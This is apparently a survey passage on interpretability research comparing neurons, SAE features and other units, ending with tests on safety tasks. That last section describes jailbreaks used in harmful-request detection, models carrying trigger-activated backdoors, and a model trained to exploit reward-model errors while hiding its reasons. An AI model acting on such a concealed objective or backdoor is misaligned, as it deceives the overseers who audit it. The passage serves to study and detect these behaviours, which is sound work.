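Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, returned to the same curves with a third kind of unit. Their method resembles an SAE, but each unit is a block of several directions instead of one:

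$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$

Here $D_g$ holds the directions in block g, $z_g$ is a short list of strengths, and S is the small set of blocks active on a given input. A single direction can represent only how strongly something is present, while a block can also represent its value within a range, such as a curve's angle. One block was active for curves at every angle, and its contribution moved around a closed loop as the curve turned through 360°.

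The loop is more complicated than a circle. Fel and colleagues divided it into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per full turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance respectively. The second wave has the same value for a curve and for the same curve turned by 180°. Olah and colleagues had noticed that some families of curve neurons respond to both, and this could explain why.

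Fel and colleagues conclude that neurons and SAE features each split a single object into pieces. This is persuasive for SAE features, since the number of pieces depends on how the SAE was trained. It is less clear for neurons, which exist in the network whatever method researchers use. If each neuron responds to its own range of angles and the ranges overlap, the layer's activations will trace a loop as the curve turns. The loop therefore follows from the neurons' responses, and the two descriptions are compatible. To show that the loop is the better unit, researchers would need evidence that later layers use it as a whole.

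### Findings that turned out to be narrower

Work on where language models store facts began with neurons and moved to larger parts. In 2022 Dai and colleagues used gradients to pick out a few MLP neurons in BERT for each fact and called them knowledge neurons. Suppressing them made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The same year, Meng and colleagues located facts in whole MLP layers. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject, was especially effective at recovering the answer. They then changed facts by editing the weights of one of these layers.

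This suggested that the restoration test shows where to edit. In 2023 Hase and colleagues compared restoration results with editing success across many facts and found almost no relationship. Edits often worked in layers where restoring activations had done little, and the choice of layer alone predicted success much better than the test did. The restoration measurements are still valid, but they are not a reliable guide to where to edit. Restoring an activation shows where information about a fact passes through the model, while an edit can succeed by overriding that information somewhere else. In 2024 Niu and colleagues found that methods for locating and editing facts also work on grammar, such as matching "this" or "these" to a noun, and argued that what these neurons store is not really knowledge.

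Yin and Steinhardt similarly narrowed the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning when they found that few-shot accuracy depends mostly on function vector heads.

A case from arithmetic shows that even a correct analysis of one network may not apply to another. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network places each number on several circles and uses trigonometry to add the angles. On a circle with frequency w, the score for a possible answer c is proportional to

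$\cos(w(a + b - c))$

which is highest when c is the correct sum of a and b.

Later that year Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling 4 gives the right answer, 8. The midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10, which is opposite 4, and 9 + 11 also comes to 8 on the clock. The network must therefore treat opposite directions alike. Its score is proportional to

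$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a + b - c))$

The extra factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the center. The network needs circles with other frequencies to handle those cases. Adding the angles doesn't have this weakness, so researchers can tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the scores depend on the difference between a and b.

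Nanda and colleagues' explanation still holds for their network. But both algorithms start with numbers arranged in circles, so a description of only the directions in which the numbers lie could be the same for both networks, even though they compute the answer differently.

### Earlier directions as fillers and roles

Several papers from 2026 reinterpret directions using the word-and-role scheme that McCoy and colleagues fitted to language models. The scheme comes from Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, which call the word a filler, multiply each filler by its role and add up the results:

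$M = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top$

Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" become

$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$

Multiplying the first matrix by the subject role gives (1, 2), the vector for "cats". In a real network, another linear transformation mixes these numbers, so the columns no longer correspond to separate words.

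McCoy and colleagues tested whether a network's directions for combinations such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object" share parts or are unrelated. They left some combinations out when they fitted the scheme, for example by excluding every list with C in third place. If the directions were unrelated, the fit would contain no information about the missing combinations, and for a list with three of them it would do no better than a random choice among the six possible arrangements. The fits did better than this for almost all the networks, so the combinations share parts.

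*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) applied the idea to the Othello model. Earlier researchers had found 192 directions in the model, one for each state (mine, yours or empty) of each of the 64 squares. The new probe learns one vector per square and one per state, and combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters, and using it to edit the model's representation of the board changed the predicted moves as expected. The researchers could also calculate the old directions almost perfectly from a full-sized version of the new probe.

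That last result is weaker evidence of shared structure than it seems, because a probe with 64 dimensions for 64 squares can reproduce any set of directions. The reduction in parameters is also partly automatic, since a probe needs only two directions per square to distinguish three states. Better evidence of shared structure is that 52 dimensions were enough for the squares, and that the learned square vectors form a surface that shows the board's rows and columns. The new unit keeps all the earlier directions and adds a modest amount of structure to them.

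Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, go further and derive whole methods from fillers and roles. They fitted the scheme to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and used it to construct probes, SAEs and activation patches without training or running them separately. The constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and the constructed SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, so several methods could be detecting the same structure. But the sentences all followed one fixed pattern, and Zhang and McCoy did not reanalyze any published finding. They also had to supply the fillers and roles themselves, so this version of the method has the same weakness as labeled directions.

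### How few cases there are

Researchers have reanalysed very few findings this way. The cases above in which the network stayed the same and the unit changed come from only three networks: GPT-2 small, InceptionV1 and the Othello model.

Researchers usually chose these findings to try out a new method on something well understood, so they are not a random sample. Gorton picked curve detectors because they are probably the best-characterized neurons in InceptionV1, and Fel and colleagues wanted a case where they knew the answer in advance. If an SAE had failed to find curves, most readers would have blamed the SAE. The sample is therefore biased toward findings that carry over, and less famous findings may carry over less often.

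The groups also overlap. Nanda worked on both reanalyses of the name circuit, and Arthur Conmy worked on the original analysis and one of the reanalyses. Cammarata helped discover the curve neurons and coauthored *Structuring Sparsity*. Lee and Wattenberg had worked on the earlier Othello directions.

| Finding | Original unit | Later unit or test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles of heads in the name circuit | Attention head | Labeled directions, SAE features | Carried over |
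| Positional signal in the name circuit | Attention head | SAE features | Restated as the side of "and" |
| Two induction heads in GPT-2 small | Attention head | SAE features | Carried over, restated as long-match and short-match heads |
| Induction heads drive in-context learning | Attention head | Function vector heads | Overturned for few-shot accuracy in larger models |
| Algorithm of a circuit | Attention head | Same tasks at other stages of training | Algorithm carried over, particular heads did not |
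| Neurons that respond to curves | Neuron | SAE features, then blocks of directions | Carried over, then restated as a loop |
| Weights that assemble curves | Neuron | None | Not retested by Gorton or by Fel and colleagues |
| Restoring activations shows where to edit a fact | MLP layer | Edits in many layers | Overturned |
| Modular addition by adding angles | Directions on circles | Other networks | Carried over for the original network, not general |
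| Board directions in the Othello model | Labeled direction | Fillers and roles | Carried over and restated |

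## Testing the neuron again with newer models and tools

The low scores that language-model neurons received in 2023 came from tests on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and on a one-layer transformer. Several groups have since tested neurons again, using larger models and better ways of describing a neuron.

Neurons in the newer models also work differently. A GPT-2 neuron takes one reading of the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. A neuron in a Llama or Qwen model takes two readings and multiplies them:

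$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$

Here x is the stream's vector, g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reading g·x acts as a gate. When g·x is 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u·x is 2 and about −5.7 if u·x is −2. But when g·x is −3 and u·x is 2, the activation is only about −0.3. A neuron with an open gate can therefore have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation, and the two signs may have different meanings.

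In 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit lab, used language models to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a subset that people had also described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. A program can therefore label neurons about as well as a person, though both might miss a lot.

### Small circuits of neurons

In November 2025 Transluce released a study by Arora and colleagues on how many neurons a behavior needs. Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on whether Llama chose a singular or plural verb, using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. They kept the neurons with the largest effects, fixed the rest at their average values, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

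Part of the improvement over earlier work came from using hidden MLP units instead of the MLP's output coordinates. But when effects were estimated by averaging gradients along a path, the circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. A method called RelP eliminated this difference. It calculates gradients as if the network were linear around the current input, for instance by treating σ(z) as a constant in SiLU(z) = z × σ(z). If z is 2, SiLU gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which overstates the input's contribution. With σ(z) held at 0.88, the gradient is 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1.76, the same as SiLU's output.

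With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Neuron circuits found this way were as sparse as SAE circuits, with no second model to train and no reconstruction error to account for.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example from Anthropic's attribution graphs. They found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. This is better evidence than the agreement task that neurons are understandable, because a circuit can be small even if no one can say what its parts mean. Agreement also depends on one property of the subject, so it may need fewer neurons than most behaviors. Since RelP holds attention patterns fixed, these circuits can't explain why a head attends where it does.

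### Rereading the examples from InceptionV1

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, went back to the vision examples that first persuaded people that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. The best known was neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes.

The Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. The training photographs include many cats and dogs, so feature visualization tends to produce images with whiskers and fur that the neuron may not depend on. The team kept its search for these images close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for images that suppress the neuron. Pointed fox faces, flames, car fronts and fireboat jets activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

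The new label covers more than the old one because it includes flames, which have nothing to do with cats or cars. But many objects have a V in their outline, so a label this broad is easy to fit to images after the fact. Researchers tested the curve neurons with artificial curves at every angle. They could test 4e:55 in the same way, using plain V shapes on a blank background, or cats and cars seen from angles that hide the V.

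The car-and-dog circuit matters more for the theory. Olah and colleagues had seen a car detector feed into several apparent dog neurons, and they inferred that the network was spreading the car feature across unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. According to 高, Cammarata's team had AI agents trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. The team concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. The car signal passes through them as something like "car seen from the front" and continues to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

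The original interpretation requires some later neuron to recover the car from that particular combination of neurons, and Cammarata found that none does. The circuit was the only published example of its kind, so the hypothesis has lost its main direct evidence from a real vision network. The toy networks still show that superposition can reduce errors.

### Retraining the network with less room

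Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer rose to 99–100%.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, we would expect networks with fewer neurons to have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

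高 describes a harsher test in which the team cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten earlier detectors for different angles, and two responded to circles.

This test is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. The toy networks used overlapping directions only for rare concepts, and tended to merge concepts that occurred together. Nearly every photograph contains curves, so the theory would also predict merging here. The comparison across sizes is more informative because it includes late layers, which represent rare concepts such as one kind of car.

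高 adds that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, although SAEs are meant to find features that respond more narrowly. This may depend on how the team trained the SAE, since curve features became more specific when Gorton strengthened the sparsity penalty.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons do respond to things that seem unrelated, and Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that already detects one thing starts to respond to something related, then to something related to that. One language-model neuron first detected "iy". It then began to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find that it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", and might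 call it polysemantic.

Under superposition, concepts share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other. Many other groupings would work almost as well, so we learn little from the one we find. If Cammarata is right, the grouping reflects how the neuron developed, and training snapshots should show each new response growing out of an earlier one. Cammarata reports seeing this in every case he has followed, including the least readable neurons of an InceptionV1 retrained with its original architecture.

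The risk is that people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. 高 gives the example of an imaginary neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends at broccoli, but a chain that long would connect many pairs of concepts. Researchers could check by mixing responses from different neurons at random and counting how often people or AI agents still find a plausible path. The order in which the responses appear during training is better evidence than the path alone, because an invented explanation is unlikely to match it.

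Even with recursive generalization, an observer who sees that the "iy" neuron is active still has to work out whether the text contains a sound or a phrase about home repairs.

### Counting readable neurons

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90% of the poles have one dominant job, often with minor offshoots on related subjects. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters.

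He warns against relying on the exact numbers, because they depend on what counts as one thing and how weak an activation is included. A neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active for MAGA hats, and a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active for steam engines. His tool also made mistakes in the other direction. It assigned the *Titanic* neuron an unrelated second function because it used only earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

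### Descriptions good enough to replace a neuron

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, replaced some of this judgment with tests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

They first found that weak activations matter little. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts on each pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect comes from roughly the top 3% of its activations and the bottom 3%, which are strongly negative.

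They then asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. For each case, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped the cases into "modes" by the similarity of these circuits, rather than by the text that activated the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. They acknowledged that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

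AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy, because even a description as loose as "places in the western United States" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random text.

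The same accuracy would also mean many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron is active and 495 of the 9,900 where it isn't.

The simulation test is much harder. The researchers ablated a neuron, had a model predict its strong activations token by token from the description, and inserted those predictions in place of the real activations. The predictions undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablation. This is the most convincing result for neurons so far, because a description has to get both the timing and the strength of the activations right, and the test measures success by the effect on the original model.

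Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. To do this, they needed some accurate information about what drives those neurons. But someone could write text that strongly activates the Colorado neuron without knowing about the tornadoes, so this test can't show that a description is complete.

All of these results depend on the text used. testingthewaters proposed trying gibberish and jailbreaks, and added that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. This test is stricter for safety work, where unusual prompts matter most.

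### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, studied the outputs of neurons. They used the Jacobian lens to find which tokens each neuron's output vector makes more likely, then checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They were responding to three common objections to studying neurons.

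One objection to using neurons as the unit of analysis is that a neuron can be active on unrelated inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neuron 2760 of layer 28 is active both for a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for whoever wrote the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. Transluce's automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its vector with the sign reversed. Reading the vector without checking the sign would give the opposite meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

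This answer works well for explaining the model's output but less well for identifying the topic of its input, because an active "John" neuron doesn't show whether the text is about hacking or scripture. The lens could also miss a second concept that no single token expresses.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is evidence against another objection, that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. If the finding holds up, researchers can compare output vectors from different layers without first learning a translation between them.

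The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that a researcher usually has to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent related concepts, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls the fact. Removing the fact is harder because no single neuron holds it.

### More neurons as models grow

The 2.9% result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

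Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises about twentyfold. The other families without experts show the same pattern:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
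| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are consistent with the circuit of 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only the neurons that distinguish a singular subject from a plural one, and fixed the others at values typical of such sentences. Keeping the loss low on ordinary text requires everything the model uses to predict each token. A researcher with a specific question may therefore need few neurons, but a complete account of even one token in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands.

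inneratom-ai also qualifies the original figure. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, which is 7.8%, but they left untouched another expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If one ranks all the neurons together instead of within each layer, it needs 12%.

Some of the apparent clarity of expert neurons may come from the router. If the router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will look specialized even if they would also respond to other text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not hold for the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

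None of this tests whether the neurons are readable. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token, and each of them could still have a clear description. inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to check Cammarata's 90% figure.

Evidence from AlexNet, an older network, is less favorable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on the principal components were more complete and easier to understand. This is compatible with the earlier finding that AlexNet's neurons match concepts better than random directions do, because principal components are not chosen at random.

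### Splitting the weights

Neurons aren't the only parts that researchers can take from the network itself. Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$

Each part reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes its result along another, $u_c$. For example,

$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \tfrac{3}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$

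If the input is (1, 1), the second part outputs zero and the first produces the whole output, (3, 3). If the input is (1, −1), only the second part contributes. If the same matrix were split into its two columns instead, both inputs would need both parts. The method searches for parts that add up to the original weights, with each input needing only a few of them. To check whether an input needs a part, researchers remove it and see whether the output changes.

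Dividing an MLP's output matrix into columns gives one part per neuron, so neurons are a special case of parameter decomposition. The method can find other parts if they work better, and it also applies to attention layers, which have no neurons of this kind. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to use different tools for different parts of a model, with parameter decomposition for attention and something like blocks of directions for the residual stream. He considers MLPs fairly tractable already.

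The parts add up to the model's weights, so they describe the model's own mechanism, whereas an SAE describes activations. However, the parts come from an optimization, so another run might produce different ones. Repeating the search with new random seeds would be as useful a check here as it was for SAEs. Linsefors cites results from VPD, Goodfire's version of the method, as evidence against superposition in MLP layers.

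### Doubts about the return to neurons

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes several prominent researchers who were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a reason to significantly change views of interpretability as a whole.

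Potts's complaint is weaker now than it was in October. Tigges and colleagues published their simulation test in November, and Shone and Dunlap, working outside Goodfire, reached a similar view of neurons. Hilton's estimate is compatible with most neurons being readable, because knowing what each neuron responds to is far from knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

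Goodfire also has a commercial interest, because it sells interpretability and benefits if people think models are easy to understand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the essay undercuts Goodfire's earlier pitch, though it supports a new one. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had presented sparse autoencoders as a breakthrough in resolving superposition. The strongest independent support for the essay comes from Arora and colleagues, who published before it and have made their code public.

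### Why the verdict changed

Neurons may look like a better unit of analysis now because the early judgment against them was wrong, because the models have changed, or because researchers have changed what they count as readable. There is some evidence for each explanation.

Some of the early evidence was wrong regardless of the model. Researchers who compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP's output weren't testing neurons in the usual sense, and Bolukbasi and colleagues made their comparison in the residual stream. If Cammarata's new analysis is right, the car-and-dog circuit never showed what Olah and colleagues thought it did. Findings about neurons that people set aside because of this evidence deserve another look.

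InceptionV1 is the best evidence that models changed, because Cammarata altered its architecture while keeping the size and data the same. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so the early researchers were right that those layers were hard to read, even if they were wrong about the reason. There is no equally controlled comparison for language models. GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B differ in size, training data and the form of their neurons, and researchers examined them with different tools.

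The standard for a readable neuron has also become more generous in some ways. The rater in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored weak activations as well as strong ones. To get the 90% figure, Cammarata counted the two poles of a neuron separately and allowed related offshoots. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the strongest activations, which the SoLU researchers had come to distrust as a guide. Their reason is that weak activations contribute little to the loss. But loss is an average over ordinary text, so a weak activation that matters only in rare situations would hardly affect it. Shone and Dunlap also changed the question from what activates a neuron to what it contributes.

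To separate these explanations, researchers could have Goodfire's agents describe the 512 neurons of the one-layer transformer, and have a person rate Qwen's neurons by the 2023 rubric without knowing which model the neurons came from. If the old neurons did well with the new tools, the early verdict was wrong. If Qwen's neurons did badly on the 2023 rubric, much of the improvement came from changing the test.

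## Tests on safety tasks: which units helped, and against what baseline

Ratings of how readable a unit is depend heavily on the rubric, as the changing scores for neurons show. Some researchers have instead compared units by how much they help with a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests or finding a behavior a model has learned to hide. People can agree on the result of such a test even if they disagree about what makes a unit readable. But a good score means little without a baseline, because a simpler method might have done just as well.

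### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help recognize harmful requests. They added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some alarming prompts into harmless ones, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. The 4,046 training examples included four jailbreaks. A separate set of 3,850 examples included two others and took its requests from different sources.

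The baseline was a linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and about 0.999 on new ones.

Combinations of about 20 SAE features could fit the training data, which the best single feature couldn't, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Smith and colleagues had expected SAE features to do better there, because a probe can pick up any pattern in the activations, including accidents of the training data, while a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to fit such accidents. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap. One cause of the gap is that SAEs discard information. A probe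 trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar requests, but 0.048 lower on new ones.

The probe detects harmful intent better than the SAE does, but this doesn't show that the model has a direction for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, and that the probe may be combining many related concepts. If so, the SAE could describe the model more accurately than the probe does, even though it is the worse detector.

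The comparison also slightly favored the probe, because the researchers had used SAE features to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and they realized that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned the same shortcut. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. They also compared SAE features with standard probes on many datasets, and the features rarely performed better.

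### Detection and steering on the same concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. They took the concepts from published descriptions of SAE features, so in principle the dictionary had a feature for each one. Each concept had 144 training passages, half of which expressed it. Some test passages were designed to mislead by using a related word in a different sense.

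For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is pulled toward the lowest rating. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Uses labeled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
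|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a common form of finetuning | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
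| Counting words | Yes | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAEs' shortfall in detection came from their feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training passages to choose a feature, instead of the published labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that these automatically generated labels tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Counting the words in a passage, which requires no access to the model's internals, detected concepts almost as well as the best methods. A language model wrote the passages that expressed each concept, and such passages tend to contain words that identify the concept. A high detection score on this test is therefore weak evidence about how Gemma represents concepts.

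The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than SAE features. As in the earlier example of French sentences, a direction can separate two groups well but steer poorly. Prompting steered better than every method that edited activations.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the steering result. They found that SAE features perform close to LoRA on *AxBench* when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. The original comparison had probably steered with many poorly chosen features. But the supervised procedure requires labels, so it loses one of the main advantages of SAEs over older methods.

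*Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 study of backdoored models, shows that a probe may tell us little about a mechanism. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger in the input switches on. Anthropic researchers had reported that simple probes, built from a few questions about whether the model is doing something dangerous, can detect when a backdoor is active. Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the same questions and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone defending against an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the trigger.

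### Looking for a hidden objective

Detection tests start with a known concept, but an auditor may not know what to look for. To recreate this situation, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, which scores responses by imitating human judgments. The researchers wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models make 52 specific errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained Claude to exploit 47 of these errors without revealing its reasons. Claude also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

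Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this:

| Team | Access | How it found the fictional documents | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviors, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Interrogation, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find them | Over 70 |

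One researcher on Team 1 used an SAE to find the fictional documents. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and inspected the active features. One was a feature for errors in reward models, and its top examples included the documents. Marks and colleagues later found that entering the same sentence into a semantic search, which finds texts with similar meanings, would have turned up the same documents. The SAE had served as a way to search the training data. With some other prompts, though, the SAE uncovered the documents and semantic search didn't.

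The hours are also hard to compare. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organizers split after one member solved the game in 90 minutes. The people who hadn't seen the solution needed 31 hours with the same tools, three times as long as the team without SAEs.

Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than any unit of analysis, since only the team without the data failed. Team 3 could have examined the weights but only talked to the model. It wrote the beginning of the model's hidden reasoning, let the model continue, and noticed mentions of reward models, which it could then search for in the training data. The advantage of having the data may not extend to objectives that arise in ordinary training, because there might be no small set of documents that spells them out. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025)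 provides a similar model on which others can test their methods.

### Neurons as ready-made tools

Shone and Dunlap tested MLP neurons on both kinds of task, without using labeled examples or training a second model. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, their automatically generated descriptions and the tokens they make more likely.

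These neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than trained classifiers, so they are most useful when there is no time or data to train a classifier. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Prompting would be a harder baseline, since it beat all the trained steering methods in *AxBench*.

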